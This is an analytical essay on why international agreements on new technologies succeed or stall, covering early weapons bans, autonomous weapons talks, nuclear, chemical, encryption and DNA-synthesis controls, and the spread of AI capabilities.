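Diplomats who fail to agree about a new technology often explain that nobody yet knows enough about it. This is sometimes true, but a government that expects to profit from the technology can give the same explanation. Rabitz cites Helm's argument that uncertainty aggravates conflicts of interest by giving states a pretext for not cooperating. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, delegates discussed a ban on shells that spread poison gas, which nobody had yet developed. The American delegate, Admiral Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected that nobody could yet prove such shells were cruel. He was right about the evidence, but his objection also preserved a possible weapon for the United States.

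The record sometimes shows whether ignorance or conflicting interests held up an agreement. If ignorance was the obstacle, talks should move forward once the facts are known, and a state's position should have little to do with its own laboratories and factories. If interests were the obstacle, the states with the most to gain from the technology should be the ones objecting, and they should change sides when their prospects change.

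### Bullets, balloons and lasers

In the 1860s engineers produced a bullet that exploded on impact, to use against ammunition wagons. By 1867 it could also explode on hitting a human body, causing horrific wounds. Russia offered to give it up if other states did the same, and called a conference in St Petersburg in 1868. Nineteen states signed a declaration renouncing explosive projectiles that weighed less than 400 grams. The signatories could not know what bullets would come next, and they wrote the ban around the one mechanism they had seen. Britain, which relied on advanced weapons to make up for a small army, also secured a clause limiting the ban to wars between the signatories, which left it free to use explosive bullets in its colonies.

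The gap in the St Petersburg Declaration's wording mattered within thirty years. In the late 1890s a British factory at Dum Dum, outside Calcutta, began making a bullet that expanded in the body instead of exploding. The British government maintained, correctly on a literal reading, that the declaration did not cover the bullet. Other states banned expanding bullets anyway at The Hague in 1899. They thought the new bullet broke the spirit of the earlier ban, and many also expected the prohibition to hurt mainly Britain. By 1907 Britain had accepted the new ban, largely to protect its reputation.

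Delegates at the 1899 conference also banned the dropping of projectiles from balloons, but only for five years. Balloons then were too inaccurate to hit a chosen target. Delegates expected steerable balloons to do better before long, and they did not want to be bound by the ban once that happened.

By the next Hague conference, in 1907, the positions had reversed. France, Germany and Italy had ratified the first ban, but all three had since made progress in aeronautics and now opposed renewing it. Britain had refused to ratify the ban in 1899, and Lord Wolseley, one of its leading generals, hoped at the time that better weapons, such as bombs dropped from balloons, would make up for a lack of numbers. Britain now feared that aircraft would threaten its supremacy at sea, and it supported the renewal.

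As the facts became clearer, all four states shifted their positions in line with their own prospects. This fits poorly with the half of Rabitz's theory about uncertainty, though not with the half about unequal capacities. It fits the veil of uncertainty better, since states could agree on a ban while nobody knew who would lead in the air. The first ban also required little sacrifice, because it would lapse before most of them expected to want the weapon. In 1907 the states settled for a rule against bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means". The first successful bombing from an aircraft followed in 1911, during Italy's war with Turkey, and by 1918 all the major belligerents had raided enemy cities.

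The ban on blinding lasers is the clearest success among the early bans. Sweden and Switzerland proposed it in 1986, before anyone had built such a weapon for the battlefield. Most governments thought the idea was science fiction and took little interest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) brought experts together and in 1994 published a pamphlet that compared lasers with the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. Early in 1995, manufacturers advertised two types of laser weapon that could blind people, and officials stopped dismissing the problem. After Human Rights Watch and others lobbied it hard, the US Department of Defense cancelled its research programme and supported the negotiations. That October, states added a ban to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiaries.

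New information did help in this case, because it got indifferent governments interested. But armies also had little to lose, since they saw little use for a weapon that mainly blinded people. They did want to keep the lasers they already used to measure distances and guide weapons, and the United States wanted the ban to leave out accidental eye injuries from such devices. The protocol therefore prohibits only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Because negotiators defined the weapon by its purpose, they did not need to predict how laser technology would develop.

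### The case for acting early

Political scientists who compared these three cases in 2025 argue that early rules have lasting value even when they fail. In their view, weapons law grows by analogy. Once states have restricted one weapon, campaigners can present the next one as similar, and governments struggle to explain why the old reasoning should not apply. They recommend judging an early rule both by whether it controlled the weapon and by what later negotiators built on it.

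The history of bullets shows fairly direct links from one text to another. When Britain resisted the ban on expanding bullets, the president of the commission considering it pointed out that the wording was close to what Britain had approved at St Petersburg. States later applied the same concern about needless suffering to weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays.

The evidence from bombing is weaker. Jurists drew up rules in 1923 against bombing intended to terrorise civilians, but the powers never adopted them. The League of Nations still invoked the rules when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s, and in 1963 a Tokyo court treated them as customary law when it considered the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. States did not agree on formal rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977, 78 years after the balloon ban. The destruction of cities in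 the Second World War might have led states to write those rules even without the earlier ban.

The comparison cannot rule this out, because it includes no weapon that states ignored at first and regulated only after widespread use. The argument is also hard to disprove, since its supporters can always count a later success as a benefit of an earlier failure. The political scientists do accept that law can get worse as well as better, and that early action does not guarantee a good result.

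Rabitz, by contrast, thinks weak early rules hold back later ones. The bullet bans are evidence against this, since the 1899 rule went well beyond the 1868 wording. It probably matters whether negotiators see the early text as a precedent to extend or a bargain they would rather not reopen.

### Synthetic biology in two treaties

Synthetic biology is the design or redesign of living things, for example by building a genome from manufactured DNA. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 covers its hostile uses without mentioning it. The convention bans biological agents that have no peaceful justification, "whatever their origin or method of production", rather than listing forbidden techniques. A virus built from synthetic DNA therefore falls under the ban just as a natural one does.

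As with the laser protocol, a definition based on purpose let states write a binding ban without knowing what scientists would invent. But compliance then depends on a laboratory's intentions. The treaty still has no verification system. Rabitz notes that its review conferences have discussed the possible misuse of synthetic biology without producing specific rules.

The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a treaty on protecting nature and sharing the benefits of genetic resources, has had more trouble with definitions. Its members use a 2016 definition that calls synthetic biology "a further development and new dimension of modern biotechnology", which does not settle where the older biotechnology ends. Ten years later, experts whom the members had asked to analyse the latest developments reported that it was unclear which applications counted as synthetic biology (Convention on Biological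 Diversity, 2026). According to Rabitz, the members' decisions on synthetic biology are non-binding and mostly repeat earlier commitments, along with general advice to be cautious.

Rabitz blames this partly on uncertainty about the technology's risks and commercial value, but he also finds that countries are divided by their research capacity. A few industrialised countries and China do most of the research. Countries that do little research ask for access to the technology and a share of the benefits, or for protection from the risks. The United States, which has never joined the biodiversity treaty, has opposed international rules that would weaken its companies' intellectual property or impose demanding risk assessments.

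ETC Group, which campaigns for stricter rules on the technology, describes the same division in an earlier round of the biodiversity talks. It reports that many diplomats arrived with instructions to seek a complete moratorium on releasing synthetic organisms. Brazil, Canada, New Zealand, Australia and Britain, which all have strong biotechnology industries, led the opposition. ETC Group is hardly neutral, but the division it reports is what one would expect if interests were driving the talks.

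Since 2018 the members have also argued about how closely to track new developments. That year they agreed that they needed regular "horizon scanning", which means searching for new developments and assessing their effects. They set up a process for it in 2022, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group focused on developing countries. The group reports that by the 2024 conference in Cali the members were divided over whether to continue it, and many developing countries wanted to give priority to inequities in research and technology.

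Outside groups wanted opposite things from the next decision. Researchers working on gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread themselves through wild populations, are among those with the most to gain from lighter rules. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD SBSTTA 28 Position Paper on Synthetic Biology* (2026) recommends helping countries develop and benefit from the technology instead of holding more assessments or horizon-scanning exercises. Third World Network's *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026) calls for a plan focused on assessment and regulation, especially for developing countries.

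The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), the draft decision that went to the members in August 2026, has square brackets around the words negotiators still disputed. They had not agreed whether members should "adopt" a plan for building up research capacity or only "take note of" it, or whether the plan is "voluntary". One version of a paragraph creates a new expert group, while in the alternative such a group is unnecessary. Negotiators also bracketed a sentence stating that no clear method existed for identifying new developments and assessing their impact on nature. The draft includes a request for a review of all work on synthetic biology under the treaty since 2010, to be ready for the members' nineteenth conference, probably in 2030.

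Third World Network blamed a lack of time for the many passages left in brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. The members still adopted a decision on synthetic biology in Yerevan that October. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) announced it as one of nearly 50 decisions.

In Rabitz's account, uncertainty declines as data accumulate. In the biodiversity talks, however, governments partly control how fast it declines, because they decide whether to pay for assessments. A state that fears regulation has a reason to limit them. The definition may have stayed unclear because the field has no clear boundary, or because the states best able to clarify it preferred to leave it vague. The published texts are consistent with both explanations.

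### Autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that the weapon compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target, so the person who launched it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone is not autonomous if its pilot selects the targets and decides whether to attack them. Some autonomous weapons use no AI.

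States began to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2014, when few armies had anything like them. They set up a formal group of government experts, which first met in 2017, and in 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. Much of the early argument was about how to define the weapons. A broad definition would include weapons already in service, such as the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles. In 2018 China proposed a very narrow one, which covered only lethal weapons that, among other things, could not be stopped once started and could learn to do more than people expected. For years Britain used the term "autonomous" only for machines that could understand a commander's wider intentions, and no such machines existed.

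Nobody in 2018 could say what these weapons would become, so very different definitions could all seem defensible. The choice of definition still affected which governments would have to give something up. China, for example, could support a ban on weapons that met its own definition without ending any useful programme. Governments used the uncertainty to serve their interests, so the two are almost impossible to separate in this dispute.

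Before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, the experts reached consensus on the elements of a possible set of rules, A News reports, but they did not settle whether the rules should be binding. Seven countries, led by Brazil, proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

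The talks ended early on 21 November with a compromise. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) describes it as a two-year mandate for the experts to write an instrument and recommend its legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had missed an opportunity.

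The sequence suggests that by the end, conflicting interests were a larger obstacle than lack of knowledge. States got stuck on whether the rules would be binding, whereas a lack of knowledge would more likely have stalled them on what the rules should cover. Russia also raised objections to the rules of procedure that forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and doubts about how a weapon will work do not easily explain those objections.

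The ban on blinding lasers also suggests that inexperience with a technology is not the main obstacle to agreement, since states had less experience with these lasers than with autonomous weapons. They negotiated on both under the same treaty, which requires consensus. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers, which were barely past the laboratory stage and which few armies wanted. In 2026 they could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty on weapons with autonomous functions, which had already raised concern in the wars in Ukraine and Sudan.

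Uncertainty may still have played some part. A government can accept vague wording in a document with no legal force and then dispute the same wording once it might become binding, so the experts' consensus may have hidden disagreements about what the words would forbid. Governments' positions also do not depend only on whether the weapons would be useful to them. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a new protocol, although it was fighting a war in which such weapons could help it.

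Any one of the CCW's 128 members can block a decision, so the failure there made opposition look more widespread than it was. In October 2026, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument, as the ICRC pointed out. Some observers and former military officers think states should prepare to negotiate outside the CCW, the Greek site InfoCom reports. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a strict standard early, but it would probably not bind the states that have done most to build them.

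### Artificial intelligence in 2026

About a hundred experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, prepare the *International AI Safety Report* for governments. The report calls the timing problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems can gain new abilities quickly, while researchers need time to learn what harm those abilities cause. If a government acts on thin evidence, its rules may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for better evidence, the harm may already have happened or be impossible to prevent.

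This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, except that the main worry about delay is that AI is progressing quickly, more than that existing systems will become entrenched. The experts describe measures that might ease the problem. One is a rule that takes effect only when specified evidence appears, such as a test showing that a model can perform a dangerous task. Another is to require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it, which shifts the burden of uncertainty from the public to the developer.

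A conditional rule has an advantage in negotiations because the parties can accept it before they know whom it will restrain. It also gives them a definite threshold to watch, which the threshold experiments suggest is valuable. But somebody has to choose the threshold, and a developer close to it will want it set higher, and the parties would also have to trust the tests.

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Only one government took part, and it could have sought a law instead, so the difficulty of getting many countries to agree can't explain why the accord is voluntary. Trump vowed on the same day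 never to "stifle" AI, so the choice seems to reflect his preferences more than a lack of knowledge. The companies may have had their own reasons for signing, including the hope of avoiding stricter rules, but those reasons can't be inferred from their signatures.

The United States and China had announced an AI dialogue a few days earlier, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. Axios reported that the American side called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. Neither had promised to limit what it builds. Governments would begin with talks like these whether they wanted to learn more before committing themselves or intended to keep racing while avoiding an accident.

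## Case histories of technologies that spread

Nuclear technology, industrial chemistry, encryption and DNA synthesis have all spread well beyond the states or firms that first had them. For each one, we can compare the group that had to cooperate for a control to work at the start with the group that had to cooperate later. If the claim about spread is right, the later group should be larger, except where a choke point kept it small.

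### Nuclear suppliers

One state had nuclear weapons in 1945. Nine had them in January 2026, with an estimated 12,187 warheads in total (Kristensen and Korda 2026, *World nuclear forces*). Many more states could have built nuclear weapons. Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and others looked into the bomb and went no further, apparently because they had no clear motive (Montgomery, *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*). The small number of nuclear powers is therefore weak evidence that controls worked, since some of these states would have stopped anyway.

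Serious controls on nuclear suppliers began after India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India called the test a peaceful explosion. It had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. The countries that exported nuclear equipment concluded that their own sales were the weak point in efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Seven of them (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) began meeting in London in 1975. The group grew, and in 1978 it published common conditions for exports.

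The Nuclear Suppliers Group needed the agreement only of the countries that could sell nuclear equipment, not of the buyers. France took part although it had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each supplier also wanted the others bound by the same rules for commercial reasons, because a country that attached strict conditions to a reactor would lose the sale to one that did not. As more countries learned to make the equipment, the group had to admit them. It now has 48 members, about a quarter of the world's states, and decides by consensus.

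### The Khan network

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European nuclear fuel company. He used them in Pakistan's weapons programme and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network evaded the supplier countries' export controls by buying ordinary industrial goods that were not yet on the export lists and by having parts made in countries outside the suppliers' group. Many of Libya's centrifuge parts came from a factory in Malaysia and passed through Dubai.

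Montgomery argues that the network nevertheless slowed its customers down. Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan stole it. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they omitted the designers' reasons for choosing particular materials and dimensions. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to use these plans. Montgomery cites Scott Kemp's estimate that the resulting design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed a simple centrifuge themselves. Khan later complained that the Iranians and Libyans lacked the trained people and infrastructure to use what he sold them.

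A. Q. Khan sold similar centrifuges to several countries, which made his customers easier to find because an order for the same parts became a warning sign. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that he was shipping equipment to Libya. They had penetrated his network so thoroughly that in 2003 they could track a cargo from the factory to the ship *BBC China* and have it stopped. Knowledge of the centrifuges later helped saboteurs damage Iran's with the Stuxnet virus.

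Montgomery calls the spread of centrifuges a success for nonproliferation. That fits Libya, which gave up its programme in December 2003, better than it fits the others. Pakistan got the bomb. North Korea chose the better of Khan's designs and soon made the parts itself, although its first test, in 2006, used plutonium and did not depend on his help. Iran's programme began with Khan's poor design, but by 2025 Israel and the United States were worried enough about it to bomb it. Kemp's comparison may partly reflect differences between countries, since those that designed their own centrifuges may have had better engineers to begin with.

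The exposure of the network increased the number of governments whose help was needed. An agreement among the main exporters was no longer enough once a single workshop in a country with no nuclear industry could supply a weapons programme. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to outlaw private trade in weapons of mass destruction and to maintain export controls on related goods.

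Even so, the production of enriched uranium and plutonium remained the most useful choke point. Libya had also bought a bomb design from Khan, but could not use it without one of these materials. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that monitoring has long concentrated on the materials because the plants that make them are harder to hide than a workshop that assembles a bomb. Blueprints and parts could spread to many countries without much increasing the number of places that could produce the material. Monitoring was still imperfect, and inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991.

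### Would 3D printing and AI hide a weapons programme?

Allison and Herzog think this advantage may be shrinking. 3D printers can make some centrifuge parts from a digital file, which could get round export controls, and AI models might supply the practical knowledge that Khan's customers lacked. Montgomery expects the net effect to be small. Printing precise parts takes considerable skill, and an order for an unusual metal powder could expose a buyer, as an order for aluminium tubes once did. Printed centrifuges also give off as much heat as conventional ones, and heat probably helped analysts find North Korea's secret enrichment plant at Kangson.

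To explore the question, Allison and Herzog built a model in which one score measures a state's ability to hide a programme and another measures everybody else's ability to find it. Hiding starts at 20 and rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. Detection starts at 50 and rises in occasional jumps, because governments have usually improved it after a crisis. The chance of detection is

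0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))

where P is the hiding score and D the detection score. Each year there is a 5% chance that some state makes a secret attempt. If hiding technology doubles about every three years, the hiding score overtakes detection after a little over six years, and the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years is 16%. If it doubles every seven months, the chance is 33%. It rises to 76% if states also make more attempts when they see that detection is failing. A large early investment in detection nearly eliminates the risk in the slow case but makes almost no difference in the fast one unless states respond in this way.

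Allison and Herzog offer these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. The formula gives a 98% chance of finding a programme when detection is ten points ahead of hiding, and a 12% chance when it is ten points behind. The results therefore depend almost entirely on when one score passes the other, which depends on starting values and growth rates that nobody has measured.

The model also combines the ability to build centrifuges with the ability to hide them, and these may grow at different speeds. An AI system that explains how to build a centrifuge weakens Montgomery's argument from history, because poor skills held Khan's customers back. But its advice does not make a hall full of centrifuges easier to hide. Unless somebody finds a way to enrich uranium in a much smaller space or with much less energy, better advice probably does more to increase the number of states that could try than to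 reduce the chance of catching them.

### Reactor safety and lock-in

Preventing reactor accidents has no comparable choke point, because each operator has to run its own plants safely. Rabitz counts reactors in 32 countries in 2024, with half of the reactors in China, France and the United States, and newcomers such as Bangladesh and Turkey are building more. All these governments have to take part in safety rules, because radiation from any of their reactors could cross a border.

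Nuclear safety is Rabitz's main example of rules that become binding without changing much in substance. The IAEA's 1978 safety standards were not binding. Within a year of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, states adopted two treaties on reporting accidents and providing help afterwards, but these largely wrote existing practice into law. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety likewise turned technical guidance into binding standards, but its provisions on shutting down unsafe reactors are vague and its rules on reporting and review are weak. Rabitz infers that lock-in was strong, since even Chernobyl did not change the substance of the rules.

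Rabitz also mentions a simpler explanation from the legal scholar Menno Kamminga, who attributed the weak rules to the nuclear industry's influence. If the industry got the rules it wanted from the beginning, they could have stayed weak without becoming any harder to change.

A later dispute provides better evidence of lock-in. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require operators to upgrade old reactors towards the standard for new ones. The United States and several other countries opposed the amendment, and in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The cost of such a rule to a country depends on how many old reactors it is running, and a country with none would have paid nothing.

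### Chemical weapons and a worldwide industry

Chemical weapons are harder for suppliers to control because thousands of ordinary factories could contribute to them. Some chemicals used in inks and dyes can also be used to make mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, therefore needed almost every government to join, and almost all have, giving it 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

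The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for use as a weapon, so it covers agents that nobody had invented when states wrote it. For inspections, it sorts chemicals into three lists. The first contains nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with almost no civilian use, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of these, for purposes such as medical research. The second contains chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts. The third contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of these a year must declare itself, and one that makes more than 200 tonnes must also accept inspections. Large plants that make other organic chemicals also have to declare themselves, because some could switch to making weapons.

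Governments collect the declarations from their own companies and pass them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, so the OPCW deals with 193 governments instead of many thousands of firms. Before the pandemic it inspected 241 industrial sites a year out of several thousand that were open to inspection, so a typical plant would go years between inspections. Members may not trade with non-members in chemicals on the first two lists, which gives a country with a chemical industry a practical reason to join. Trade restrictions also gave countries a reason to join the Montreal Protocol.

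Eight member states declared stockpiles totalling more than 70,000 tonnes, and they had destroyed all of them by July 2023. But members have broken the rules. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. Chlorine isn't on any of the lists because water treatment and industry depend on it. Britain and other governments blame Russia for using Novichok nerve agents against the former spy Sergei Skripal in 2018 and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Russia, which declared in 2017 that it had destroyed its stockpile, denies this.

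These violations came to light because the weapons were used. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but none ever has. The known violations involved state programmes. No civilian plant under routine inspection has been proven to have secretly supplied a weapons programme, either because the inspections deter this or because they fail to detect it.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It was mainly a government and military technology until the 1970s, when academic researchers published methods that let strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The US government classed encryption software as a munition, and in the early 1990s it generally let companies export mass-market products only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible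 values. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley used about 250 networked computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

This control had an effect for some years. A few American companies made the most popular browsers and operating systems, and they often sold one version with weak encryption everywhere rather than maintain two. These companies were a choke point, but others could replace them. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and copies soon circulated abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a printed book, which could legally leave the country, and volunteers overseas scanned a later edition into their computers.

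By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had identified 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Foreign customers whom American firms had to turn away could buy these products. The United States had tried to extend its controls to other countries, and in 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states, agreed to restrict strong mass-market encryption. But they exempted public-domain software, which included much of what people would have used instead. In January 2000, the US government lifted most of its restrictions.

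The availability of encryption abroad was one of several reasons for relaxing the export rule. A federal court had ruled in 1996 that source code was a form of speech, and American companies were lobbying hard over lost sales. Both pressures would have existed without any foreign products, but they would have mattered less to officials who still believed that the rule was keeping strong encryption out of foreign hands.

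In 2015, fifteen years after the government gave up the control, researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the weak "export" keys. An attacker could force a connection to use them, so software written to comply with the old rule was still making people less secure.

### DNA synthesis

Laboratories have long ordered custom DNA from specialist companies, which build it from a sequence the customer sends. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how companies like his own screen these orders. The supplier compares each order with known sequences from pathogens and toxins. If one matches, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many suppliers follow a common procedure voluntarily, but screening costs money and delays orders, so a company may win business by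 skipping it, a temptation nuclear exporters also faced before 1975.

The choke point also extends beyond the United States. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, so a customer turned away by an American provider could try one abroad. ChinaTalk suggests adding screening to the agenda of the US–China talks on AI, partly because screening would place little burden on AI developers.

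ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records that the US government made screening a condition of its research grants in 2024, then decided a year later to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of the sequence) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, has verified. They must also confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and remain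 ineligible for up to five years, and a violation can count against their whole institution.

A laboratory that owns a benchtop machine can make DNA without ordering it from a company. Under the new policy, a machine must not run any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This moves the point of control from the DNA company to the machine's manufacturer, but it works only for new machines. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University has warned that many older ones are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but does not require it.

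Other critics worry about gaps in the policy, which does not bind privately funded or foreign laboratories. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, whom 王 also quotes, points out that someone could order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. The 2024 framework started with a limit of 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, so the new limit makes this more laborious. Suppliers also have to keep their screening software up to date. In October 2025 a study in *Science* reported that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past the software, although the screening companies had issued fixes by the time the study appeared (Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*).

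Two bills in Congress would extend screening beyond federal grantees. The Senate bill, which Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed an open letter asking Congress for such a law (The Decoder, *AI can now coach amateur virologists*). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them. Suppliers with no interest in the American market would not have this reason to comply.

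Screening may not need to cover every supplier. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen, that 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and that outsiders should not be able to tell which ones might let an order through. If exactly 80% screen and nine in ten of those recognise a given sequence, someone who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of being caught on the first order, but someone who knows which suppliers do not screen can avoid being caught. Incomplete coverage can therefore deter people only while the gaps stay secret, and a persistent buyer may learn where they are.

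### How spread changed the number of necessary participants

| Technology | Whose cooperation was enough at first | Whose cooperation is needed now | Remaining choke point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Seven exporting countries | 48 suppliers, with export controls in every UN member | Enriched uranium and plutonium |
| Reactor safety | The first few countries with reactors | 32 countries | None for accidents |
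| Chemical weapons | The industry was already widespread | Nearly every government | Some listed ingredients |
| Encryption | A few American software companies | No realistic group would be enough | None |
| DNA synthesis | A small number of suppliers | Suppliers in many countries and makers of benchtop machines | Ordered DNA and new machines |

The set of necessary participants grew in every case where it could be tracked over time, which supports the claim about spread. How much it grew depended less on the number of holders than on whether each new holder still needed something from others. Anyone with a copy of PGP could make another for free, but anyone with Khan's blueprints still needed a plant to produce uranium, so monitors had a manageable number of plants to watch even after the blueprints had spread.

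The chemical case shows that a rule is possible even when nearly everyone has to take part. The agreement gained 193 members because national governments could take responsibility for their own companies and because staying out was bad for trade. Neither condition would have helped with encryption, because a government cannot take responsibility for programmers it cannot identify, and people who share free software have no exports to lose.

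Spread also made several of these technologies easier to observe. Anyone could download PGP and study how it worked, and the parts common to Khan's machines revealed who his customers were. Observers could see the technology itself and often who had it, but particular uses could stay hidden. Officials who knew exactly how PGP worked still could not read messages encrypted with it, and inspectors who knew of every chlorine plant in Syria could not have told from the plants that the air force would drop the gas on a town.

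Knowing where a technology is does not make it easy to take back. The US government cannot recall PGP, and it has not tried to compel laboratories to return their older benchtop machines. Governments did destroy their declared chemical weapons stockpiles, but only eight had declared any, and most of those no longer wanted the weapons. Every country kept industrial chemistry, which was the technology that had spread.

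## Measurements of how fast AI capabilities spread

A. Q. Khan's customers could copy his blueprints, but they still needed a plant to enrich uranium. AI developers face a similar constraint. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes three inputs to an AI system: algorithms, data and computing power, often called "compute". Algorithms and data are easy to copy or steal, but compute requires specialised chips from a supply chain with several choke points. A capability can therefore spread in two ways. Other developers may become able to afford the compute to reproduce it, or the original developer may publish the finished model, which others can then use without having to reproduce it.

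### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, analyse how reproduction gets cheaper. In their model, a developer spends money on computing operations and turns those operations into performance. If i is the money, b the number of operations and p the performance, then

b = h(i) and p = a(b), so p = a(h(i))

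where h depends on the price of hardware and a on the quality of the algorithms. Both improve with time. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

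The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the best-funded developers can reach levels nobody has reached before. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can at first train a model with capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor can do so first, then the company and finally the individual, by which time the large investor has moved well beyond X.

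Suppose capability X needs a training run of 10^26 operations, and better algorithms cut that requirement threefold each year. After three years, it needs 10^26 ÷ 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. If a rented chip performs 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour and costs $2 an hour, the price of the run falls from about $140 million to about $5 million. If hardware also keeps improving at its earlier rate, the price falls to about $1.9 million, and a company that still spends $140 million can do the equivalent of about 76 of the original runs.

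The example holds spending constant, but the leading developers have been spending more. The number of operations in the largest training runs doubled about every six months after 2010, or 64-fold in three years. An actor with a fixed budget can therefore reach what used to be the frontier and still fall further behind the leaders. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at a few large developers and later in many places.

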